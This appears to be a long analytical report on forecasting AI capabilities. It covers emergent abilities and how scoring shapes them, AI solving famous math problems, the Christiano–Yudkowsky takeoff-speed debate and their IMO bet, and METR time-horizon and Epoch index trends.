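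One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation increased by several orders of magnitude, then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at about 10²³. Some techniques also had thresholds. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more.

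The flat part of such a curve can be misleading. In a test called Word in Context, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design trained with about eight times as much computation, later scored well above chance. Someone extrapolating from GPT-3 would have predicted continued failure, and the developers' explanation would have seemed to support that prediction.

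In 2023 *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. For example, a sum is marked right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 80% of the time gets 33% of the answers right, and at 95% per digit it gets 77%, as in the five-step column above. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit instead. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that larger models got progressively more digits right, so the ability to add grew gradually.

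Sparse data make the effect look stronger. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes this as plotting a few scattered points from the curve xⁿ. Suppose a developer trains a model with 80% success per step and then one ten times as large with 99%. On a 20-step test, the developer sees only two scores, 1% and 82%, and can't tell whether performance rises steeply or jumps between them. These studies plot performance against training computation, so a jump on their graphs isn't necessarily a jump in time. How fast the improvement arrives depends on how quickly companies build larger models.

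The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that small models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explained only part of the pattern, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require getting a long answer completely right. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

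The best test of the reply is to score multiple-choice questions gradually and see whether the jump goes away. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), did this on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. One of their measures was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Another was the Brier score, for which lower is better:

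Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

N is the number of questions, and ŷᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j on question i. yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives the correct option 25%, one wrong option 50% and two others 12.5% each. Its Brier score on that question is 0.84. If training moves 10 percentage points from the leading wrong option to the correct one, the score improves to 0.61. The model still picks the wrong option, by 40% to 35%, so its accuracy on the question is zero both before and after the change.

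Both of these gentler measures took off only once the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level, and accuracy took off at about the same point. If harsh scoring were the whole explanation, the gentler measures should have improved gradually from the start, so this is good evidence that some thresholds lie in the models themselves. It doesn't show that every example from 2022 reflects such a threshold, and for long sums Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation still seems right to me.

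One possible cause of the remaining thresholds is that gains on some questions offset losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, scores on the hard questions first fell and later rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and then rose steadily. At first these changes offset each other, so the total hardly moved. It began to rise sharply when scores on the easy questions recovered from their dip. In such cases, a forecaster who looks only at the total misses earlier changes that could help predict the jump.

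### Predicting when an ability will appear

Researchers have had some success in predicting thresholds before models reach them. Wu and Lo used the separate curves for easy and hard questions to predict both the threshold and the performance beyond it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several other methods. One predicts a model's pretraining loss from the amount of computation used to train it, then predicts its score on a task from that loss. Another tests small models on related tasks that they can already partly do.

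The survey also lists PassUntil, in which researchers keep running a small model on a task until it succeeds. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model with 60% success per step finishes about once in 27,000 attempts, a model with 70% about once in 1,250, and a model with 80% about once in 87. In a test of a hundred attempts, the first two would most likely both score zero. With enough attempts, researchers can measure these tiny success rates and extend the trend.

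There may be a limit to how precise such forecasts can be. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares language models that differ only in size and in the random numbers used to set up training, with ten versions of each size. Depending on those random numbers, some of the smallest models never learned a task that required repeating an earlier pattern, while all ten versions learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Larger models learned it sooner on average, but the point in training at which they did so varied from one version to the next.

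If this holds for much larger models, a forecaster could estimate the chance that a model of a given size will have an ability, and the average trend could be smooth even though each model learns abruptly. But a company that trains one expensive model gets only one of the possible outcomes. The tasks were simple and the models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so luck could matter much more or much less in a commercial model.

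*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that Schaeffer and colleagues were disputing unpredictability and never told researchers to stop using all-or-nothing scores. They don't count an ability as emergent if a more gradual measure lets forecasters predict the jump, even if the all-or-nothing score does rise sharply.

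Users may care only about the all-or-nothing score. A customer with an insurance claim gets no benefit from an agent that performs 19 steps correctly and then pays the wrong person, and a bookkeeper can't use a total with four correct digits out of five. For them, an agent that goes from fully completing 12% of tasks to 82% has gone from a nuisance to something they might rely on, however gradually its success per step improved. Complete success is therefore usually the better measure of what the change is worth, although partial credit is better for predicting it.

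An agent with 95% success per step is already useful if a person checks its work and can easily fix one bad step, since it makes one mistake per claim on average. The jump therefore comes partly from requiring the agent to work alone.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics allows even less error than insurance, because a proof with one false step that nobody can repair proves nothing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published by djbinder on 2 December 2026, counted solutions to the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for one year was four.

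AI Impacts' method gives a rough estimate of the jump's size. At most 31 solutions in 34 years is about 0.9 a year, so 32 solutions in half a year represent at least 35 years of progress at that rate. At the rate of the best earlier year, they represent eight years of progress. The first comparison would make this a moderate jump in AI Impacts' terms, but because it consists of many results over several months, it may be better described as a sharp change in the rate than as a single step.

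Counts of solved problems can mislead. On a website that tracks questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 questions changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but in some cases people had only found a solution that was already years old (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) judged that mathematics had probably sped up but that the value of AI's contribution was hard to quantify. Ranking problems by mentions helps with both problems. It favours questions that many mathematicians follow, for which an overlooked solution is less likely, and it gives the counter less freedom to pick problems that AI happened to solve.

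AI seems to be good at more than finding counterexamples, which are single cases that refute a general claim and which a computer might find by trying many candidates. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share in OpenAI's release of 6 October, counting 78 counterexamples (21%) among papers on 372 open problems.

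AI's mathematical ability had been improving for years before the improvement showed in the count. Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier, AI systems had trouble with word problems from primary school. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that in July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which few mathematicians had expected so soon. But a model as good as a strong student could not add to a list of problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve, just as an aeroplane without the range to cross the Atlantic could not set a record for crossing it.

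An open problem is one that mathematicians haven't solved, so the easiest open problems are all just beyond what mathematicians have achieved so far. A model that gets past that point can solve many of them at about the same time. Similarly, the ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly, but their results against any particular champion went from heavy losses to easy wins within a limited part of that rise. A program rated 400 points below a champion should score about 9% against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

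General AI scores had been rising more evenly than the count of famous problems solved. METR's time horizon was still following its exponential trend in May 2026, just before the six months that djbinder counted. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam had risen fast, but with visible progress throughout. The count of famous problems solved had shown no similar build-up, never exceeding four in a year. A threshold would produce this contrast, although the models may also have improved unusually fast that summer and autumn.

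Effort increased as well as ability. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, far more than any group of mathematicians could seriously attempt in a season. Leech and colleagues put the typical cost of a result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can try every problem on a list and publish whatever solutions it finds. Some of the jump may come from problems that a determined specialist could have solved but that had never attracted enough attention. That explanation is less likely for the most famous problems.

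The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of the 4,000 it was given. If every problem were equally hard and needed a long chain of correct steps, halving the error rate per step would raise that 6% to about 24%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some of the 4,000 are surely so far beyond the model that a few more correct steps wouldn't solve them.

The count of the 100 most-discussed problems also has a ceiling. Sixty-eight are left, and at 32 every six months they would run out in just over a year. The remaining problems are presumably harder on average, so the count could slow sharply in 2027 even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

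## The arguments for expecting gradual progress or sudden jumps in AI

AI's scores on general measures of capability had been rising fairly steadily for years before it began solving famous mathematical problems in large numbers. Forecasters can cite the scores as evidence for gradual progress or the solved problems as evidence for sudden jumps. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing about which to expect in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as Hanson's successor on the gradual side. In autumn 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to pinpoint their disagreement in a long written exchange.

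### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano argued in 2018 that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect. He concluded that somebody will build the worse version first, and that it will already have changed the world by the time the better one arrives. For example, if a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI powerful enough to take over the world, somebody could have made enormous profits six months earlier by spending $5 billion on a weaker one that transformed the economy.

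Christiano expects jumps in fields where few people work. His example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Before AlphaGo, a single programmer had done most of the work on one of the leading Go programs. Then DeepMind, a large laboratory, took up the problem. Christiano thinks even that jump was equal to only a few years of progress at the earlier rate. As a field becomes more valuable, more people enter it and use up the easy gains, so each advance should be smaller relative to the field.

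Christiano's "gradual" scenario is still fast. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The world economy now grows 3% to 4% a year and doubles in about twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, which would feel like an upheaval to anyone living through it. He gave about a 30% chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it.

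Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions come first but denies that they have to be useful. The Wright brothers' earlier machines did not fly 80% as well as the one that flew. Similarly, the first nuclear reactor was already close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it could do so. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a single neutron produces about a thousand in total and the reaction dies out. If the average is about 0.2% higher, at 1.001, that neutron has about 22,000 descendants in the ten-thousandth generation alone, and the growing reaction makes a bomb or a power station possible.

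Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the pattern of gradual progress he describes. But physicists had strong reasons to expect that jump, and he has not found similarly strong reasons to expect one in AI.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who took part in the exchange, explained the disagreement with an analogy to aviation. In her analogy, Christiano thinks AI has already had its first flight, in a crude machine that made little immediate difference, and is now going through the years of investment needed to turn such machines into airliners. Yudkowsky thinks everything so far belongs to the history of travel before the Wright brothers. The five years since the exchange fit Christiano's version better, since language models are now products with enormous numbers of users, while METR still doubts that the best of them could fully automate AI research. But this is only weak evidence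 against Yudkowsky's view, because he said in 2021 that ten years of useful AI without general intelligence would surprise him only mildly.

### Small gains, separate services and people in the gaps

Hanson argues that innovation consists mostly of many small gains, and that a few big discoveries don't account for an unusually large share of progress in AI. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 exchange, argued that progress should be gradual when thousands of people contribute to a field, because their successes and failures average out.

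Suppose a field has 100 projects, each with a 10% chance of adding one point to some measure in a year. Progress averages 10 points a year, typically varying by about 3. If the same effort goes into 10,000 projects, each with a 10% chance of adding a hundredth of a point, the average is still 10, but the typical variation shrinks to 0.3.

Averaging across many projects doesn't smooth out progress if one project can outweigh all the others, as Yudkowsky expects the first truly general system to do. It also doesn't work if the projects succeed or fail together. AI projects have become somewhat more linked in this way, since many companies now build their customer service agents on the same few language models. When those models improve, thousands of products can improve in the same month.

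The engineer Eric Drexler holds the view closest to an extrapolation from progress in automating customer service and search. In 2019 he proposed that AI would develop as a widening set of automated services, including services that help to build new ones, with no need for a single all-purpose agent. Companies do sell AI much as he described, for instance as agents that only handle refunds. But the largest recent improvements in customer service and search came from general language models, which their developers had not built for either job. Drexler's account therefore fits AI products better than it fits the general models behind them, which is where a sudden jump in capabilities would start.

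Another argument for gradual change is that AI's effects will be gradual because people do whatever the machines can't. If science involves a hundred kinds of task and AI can do five, people do the other 95. Some time later AI does 15 and people do 85, and there is no particular day when the machines take over. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes AI development itself this way, with a coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work and later systems that do 2%, 5% or 50%.

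Even so, a steady rise in the share of a job that AI does can produce a sharp rise in how fast the job gets done, for example if AI does its part 100 times as fast as people do theirs.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

Automating the last tenth of the work adds far more speed than automating the first nine tenths. Christiano replies that people won't be a serious bottleneck by the time they leave a process, because a company that could work ten times faster without them would remove them early, even if the machine did their steps somewhat worse. This argument is convincing for tasks like issuing refunds, where a mistake does little harm, but less so where the law requires a person's approval or a mistake would be a disaster. Christiano himself thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people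 are unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for a long time, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then change their minds.

### One missing part

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo added few new ideas to existing technology, yet in his view it broke the trend in Go. He also points to Bitcoin, which had no predecessor that used most of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions.

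Christiano's rule about crowded fields could fit such cases, but perhaps too easily. One commenter on the debate observed that its predictions depend on how broadly one defines a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a defender of the rule can say that the successful approach was its own small field.

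Christiano replied that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. He argued that in an important field, people notice and invest in the new method well before it overtakes the old one, so a forecaster can plot the progress of both and estimate when they will cross.

Search is a test case that neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano chose. It was among the most valuable uses of software, so Google and Microsoft had strong reasons to look for improvements. Yet BERT overtook the existing ranking methods about three months after its release, which gave ranking specialists very little time to watch it catch up. That speed favours Yudkowsky, but the size of the gain favours Christiano, because BERT only improved a product that already worked and is therefore a poor model for a change that would transform the world economy within a year.

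Forecasters can answer Yudkowsky's objection about measures chosen in retrospect by naming the measure in advance. Christiano suggested several, such as the yearly gain in the ratings of Go programs or the fall in the computing power needed for a fixed task. Yudkowsky agreed that the second would be interesting to measure but doubted that it tracked anything important. METR's time horizon now partly answers his objection, because results added after METR introduced it can't have influenced the choice of measure. Those results show only that progress on this measure stayed smooth, and an ability that METR's tasks don't cover could still have jumped.

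### Chimpanzees and cheetahs

Yudkowsky relies most on the precedent of human evolution. Within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees, humans went from chipping stones to building spacecraft, although natural selection had favoured them only for skills like making tools and outwitting each other. A fairly small genetic change must have brought a very wide range of abilities. Yudkowsky argues that if such a change was possible in brains, developers may come across something similar in software.

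Christiano replies that chimpanzees are bad at science because evolution didn't select for scientific ability, whereas developers deliberately make each AI system as useful as they can. An AI as capable overall as a chimpanzee would have been trained to do useful work, so its abilities would be very different from a chimpanzee's. He argues that human engineering resembles the evolution of traits that were selected for, such as running speed, which improved gradually.

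Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to investors who back whichever species is fastest. They would have put their money into cheetahs and falcons for millions of years and ignored humans, who were slow until they had accumulated enough knowledge to build engines. Companies could likewise invest heavily in today's most profitable AI and neglect the line of research that later overtakes everything else. Christiano objected that general intelligence would have helped the investors long before engines, since humans are good at breeding animals. He argued that a half-developed general AI should similarly be useful to people who design robots.

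Christiano's reply is a strong argument that AI need not repeat the human pattern, but a weaker one that it won't, because developers optimise for what customers will pay for now, which may not include the ability that matters most later. Ngo set out to criticise Christiano's answer on evolution in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but doing so moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Shulman also doubted the premise. He saw little evidence that some fundamental new mechanism separates humans from chimpanzees, and more evidence that larger brains and accumulated culture do.

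Recent AI provides some evidence against the view that generality arrives all at once. Language models became able to write code, pass exams and prove theorems over several years, with many partial successes along the way. This is unlike the jump from chimpanzee to human as Yudkowsky describes it. He can answer that these models still lack the crucial part, and no result from existing models could refute that.

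### Does narrow software belong in the same class?

Any forecast from history needs a reference class, and each side has accused the other of choosing a convenient one. Yudkowsky compared the study of jumps in ship sizes and bridge lengths to an attempt, at the dawn of humanity, to forecast spaceflight from how high various animals could fly. Another critic of Christiano argued that if physicists feared a particle collider could destroy the Earth, they would have to check the physics rather than take comfort in how small its budget was compared with the world economy.

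Cotra defended a modest version of the historical comparison. It concerns how often people find one idea that greatly improves something they are already trying hard to improve, so bridges and AI need not share any mechanism. That frequency is a reasonable starting point for a forecaster who knows nothing else, but it should matter less the more the forecaster knows about how a particular technology works.

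The objection is especially strong for customer service and search. For most of the sixty years, each program did one job, and improving it didn't improve the others. Advances in separate programs came at different times, so their average rose evenly. But pretraining a better language model can improve the shop agent, the airline agent and the search engine at once. A smooth average over many separate programs is therefore poor evidence about how a single system underlying all of them will improve.

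A forecaster could restrict the reference class to general learning systems, but these have existed for less than a decade. Within customer service and search, that leaves little more than BERT's jump and the steep rise in telecom scores. Chess programs and image classifiers add more cases, though they were also narrow. The human brain is the only completed example of general intelligence, and one example isn't enough to estimate how often jumps occur. The forecaster therefore has to choose between many cases that differ from AI in an important way and a few that resemble it. The older customer service record, from ELIZA to the intent lists, is in the first group and deserves little weight as evidence for either gradual progress or sudden jumps.

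### What would count against each view

Christiano said that a major AI application built on a clever insight, in a field with few people working on it, would seriously challenge his view. The challenge would be greater the closer the application came to transforming the economy. He also expected very large speculative investment in any approach well before it could do anything drastic.

During the exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that a program called EfficientZero might refute Christiano's view outright. It had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. By one outside estimate, the previous comparable program needed around four times as much. Christiano guessed that the two preceding years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not extraordinary. Few people were competing on that test, and it had almost no commercial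 value. His defence was sound, but it shows that an event must meet several conditions before it counts as evidence against his view.

Yudkowsky admitted that he found it harder to name such an event. He thinks the future is mostly unpredictable, and the jump he is most confident about would come too late for anyone to settle a bet. He said that if AI clearly caused world output to grow by 10% in one year, that would look like Christiano's prediction coming true. In comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he listed other events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model and $10 million salaries for ordinary programmers. Christiano didn't expect the salaries, and he expected spending on that scale only after the dangerous period had begun.

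A forecaster who rules out very little can still be compared with one who rules out a lot. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes each year, and one of them is that the trend continues. A forecaster who says anything could happen gives each outcome 10%. Another gives 60% to the trend and divides the rest equally among the other nine, at about 4.4% each. The second forecaster assigns six times as much probability as the first to what happens in years when the trend continues, and the first assigns 2.25 times as much as the second in years when it breaks. Over many years, the second scores better if the trend holds more than about a third of the time. Christiano offered to be judged in this way on almost any measure of AI. Yudkowsky hesitated partly because he also expected most benchmark trends to continue for at least one more step, so the two would have had nothing to bet on.

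### The Olympiad bet

They did find one question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% of them win gold.

Christiano first said 4%. He raised this to 8% after looking through ten past contests and seeing that four correct problems had sometimes been enough for gold. The forecast for a similar question on the site Metaculus was also about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled it to at least 16%. When Christiano wrote up the terms in early 2022, he used 8% for himself and 16% for Yudkowsky. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

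In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took two to three days to solve them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a version of the general model Gemini read the problems in ordinary language, solved five of the six within the time limit and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded its answers. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that an OpenAI model got the same score, as graded by three former medallists, and that prediction markets had priced gold as unlikely that year. Neither model solved the sixth problem. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

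The likelihood ratio measures how much such a result should shift a neutral observer toward one forecaster over another. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. Its base-2 logarithm expresses the same evidence in bits.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by the end of 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1 bit |
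| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | 0.13 bits |

An observer who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky a two-thirds chance of being the better guide. One who had started at 10% would move to 18%. Starting from equal trust, it would take three or four independent results of this strength to reach odds of ten to one in his favor.

Even this probably overstates how strong the result is as evidence about jumps. The 8% and 16% were two people's guesses after a few hours' thought, and neither figure follows from a theory of gradual or sudden progress. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave reasons in advance for treating the result as weak evidence. There was almost no trend in Olympiad scores to extrapolate, few people had worked on automated theorem proving, and it had little economic value, so Christiano's claims about crowded and valuable fields barely applied. He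 nevertheless said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, slightly more than a likelihood ratio of two would justify. One reader thought a ratio of about 1.05 was more appropriate, which would raise 30% only to 31%.

Both men had also thought this outcome unlikely. A third commenter gave it a 30% chance at the time, and the result favours that forecast over Yudkowsky's by nearly as much as it favours Yudkowsky's over Christiano's. The medal is better evidence that well-informed people underestimated the pace of AI in mathematics than it is for either side of their dispute.

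The scores, however, rose smoothly, by one problem a year. The best AI result was 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In July 2026, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored the full 42, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

The real improvement in 2025 was larger than seven points, because the 2024 systems had far more time and human help. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that week that such changes in conditions can turn a contestant who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist. Still, a forecaster who saw the silver in 2024 could have expected gold soon afterwards without a theory of sudden jumps.

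## Trend lines for general AI capability and how forecasts from them have fared

The Olympiad has only six problems a year, too narrow a record to show how AI in general is improving. Forecasters mostly use two broader measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both have risen fairly steadily for years. People who extended the time horizon at its long-run rate predicted too little progress for 2026, while some who expected a sharp acceleration in 2025 predicted too much.

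### From human task times to a time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long people need to do them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. They take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a working day. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can.

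METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data, report that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid times for 29% of the 228 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

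METR then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve estimates the agent's probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. The left side is zero at that length, so log₂ t = α / β.

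When METR published time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve, giving α of about 4.0 and β of about 0.56.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
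| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

People often misread the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest, much like the hypothetical Agent B that was reliable on half of its customer requests. METR's contractors had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, while somebody who knew the code well might need much less time.

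METR's method doesn't assume exponential growth. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, it estimates time horizons without using release dates, so the steady doubling appears only when the horizons are plotted against time.

### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* instead combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. This is difficult because a score of 60% on one test has no fixed relation to 60% on another, which is also why customer service scores could not form a single series.

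The index uses item-response theory, a set of methods that examiners developed for comparing people who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty at the same time, by looking for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A typical formula is:

expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−s(A − D))]

A is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

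Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 80%, and a new model took only a hard test and scored 60%. A third model took both, scoring 95% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one. If s is 1 and the easy test's difficulty is set to 0, the formula gives the following abilities.

| Model | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3.8) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | not taken (8% expected) | 1.4 |
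| Took both | 95% | 30% | 2.9 |
| New | not taken (99% expected) | 60% | 4.2 |

The third model took both tests, and its scores show that the hard one is 3.8 units harder, so the other two models can be compared. With hundreds of real scores, no set of values fits perfectly, so the program uses the set with the smallest overall error. The comparison is only as reliable as the scores of models that took both tests. If the third model had scored 99.9% on the easy test, a couple of unlucky answers could have greatly changed the estimated difficulty of the hard test.

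The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so only differences between scores can be compared. A score of 174 is not "3% better" than 169. The index covers more than METR's measure because Epoch AI can add any benchmark that has been run on some of the same models as the other benchmarks. But Nguyen and Fithian note that index points are harder to interpret than hours of work.

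On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at the top with 169 points, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 with 166. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. The gain put the index above its trend but is much too small to count as a discontinuity.

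Differences of two or three points on the index shouldn't be given much weight. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164 when Astra first topped the index. By late October the scores were 169 and 166, most likely because new test results had changed the fit. Lee also gave Astra 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering alone, compared with Fable 5.1's 167 on software engineering. If those scales are comparable, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress.

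A general index, like the average over short and long tasks in the earlier example, can rise steadily while scores on one test rise sharply. Mantell and Stewart describe a test based on the video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. On its old trend, the index would have risen by seven points in that time. At the game's hardest setting, the best model still won only 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

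The index's linear rise may be consistent with the time horizon's exponential rise. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon raises α by the same amount, β, so steady growth in ability on a scale like Epoch AI's would appear as a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate. If the two measures track the same progress, one doubling of the horizon has recently corresponded to four or five index points.

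### The doubling time fell from seven months to under four

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also said that progress might have sped up in 2024, though it had only a handful of models to go on. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

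In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its test, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person more than eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new tasks, the horizon of models released since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months. The update of 20 November by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. A horizon that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) over d months, which gives these results.

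| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| January 2026 | 4.3 months | 7 times | 48 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

Two-year forecasts based on the oldest and newest estimates therefore differ by a factor of about nine. If the best models can now do tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, in two years they would be able to do tasks that take about 11 working weeks at a doubling time of seven months, or about two working years at 3.6 months. Models that can do 11-week tasks might be useful assistants on large projects, while models that can do two-year tasks could carry out many such projects alone.

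Some of the change comes from how METR made the estimates rather than from acceleration. Its first estimate covered models from 2019, but the January estimate covered only those released since 2023. On the old set of tasks, the models since 2023 had doubled their horizon every 165 days, or 5.4 months. The choice of period therefore accounts for the drop from seven months to 5.4, and the new tasks account for the drop from 5.4 to 4.3. METR also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available and others that had been far behind the leading models.

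There is still reasonable evidence that progress sped up. The doubling times that ryan_greenblatt compared all come from a single version of the test, and they get shorter from one period to the next. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives some further support. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, so a model that can do the shorter ones can soon do the longer ones too. GPT-4, at about four minutes, was near the bottom of this range in 2023, and models moved through the range over the next two years. Since then, each doubling has required models to do tasks that get harder as they get longer, yet the doublings have come faster.

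### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised one of the earliest public tests of AI forecasting by asking professional forecasters to predict what the best scores on several benchmarks would be in June 2022. When they made their forecasts, the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, was 6.9%. Their central prediction was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had expected the odds of a correct answer to roughly double, and the odds rose almost 14-fold.

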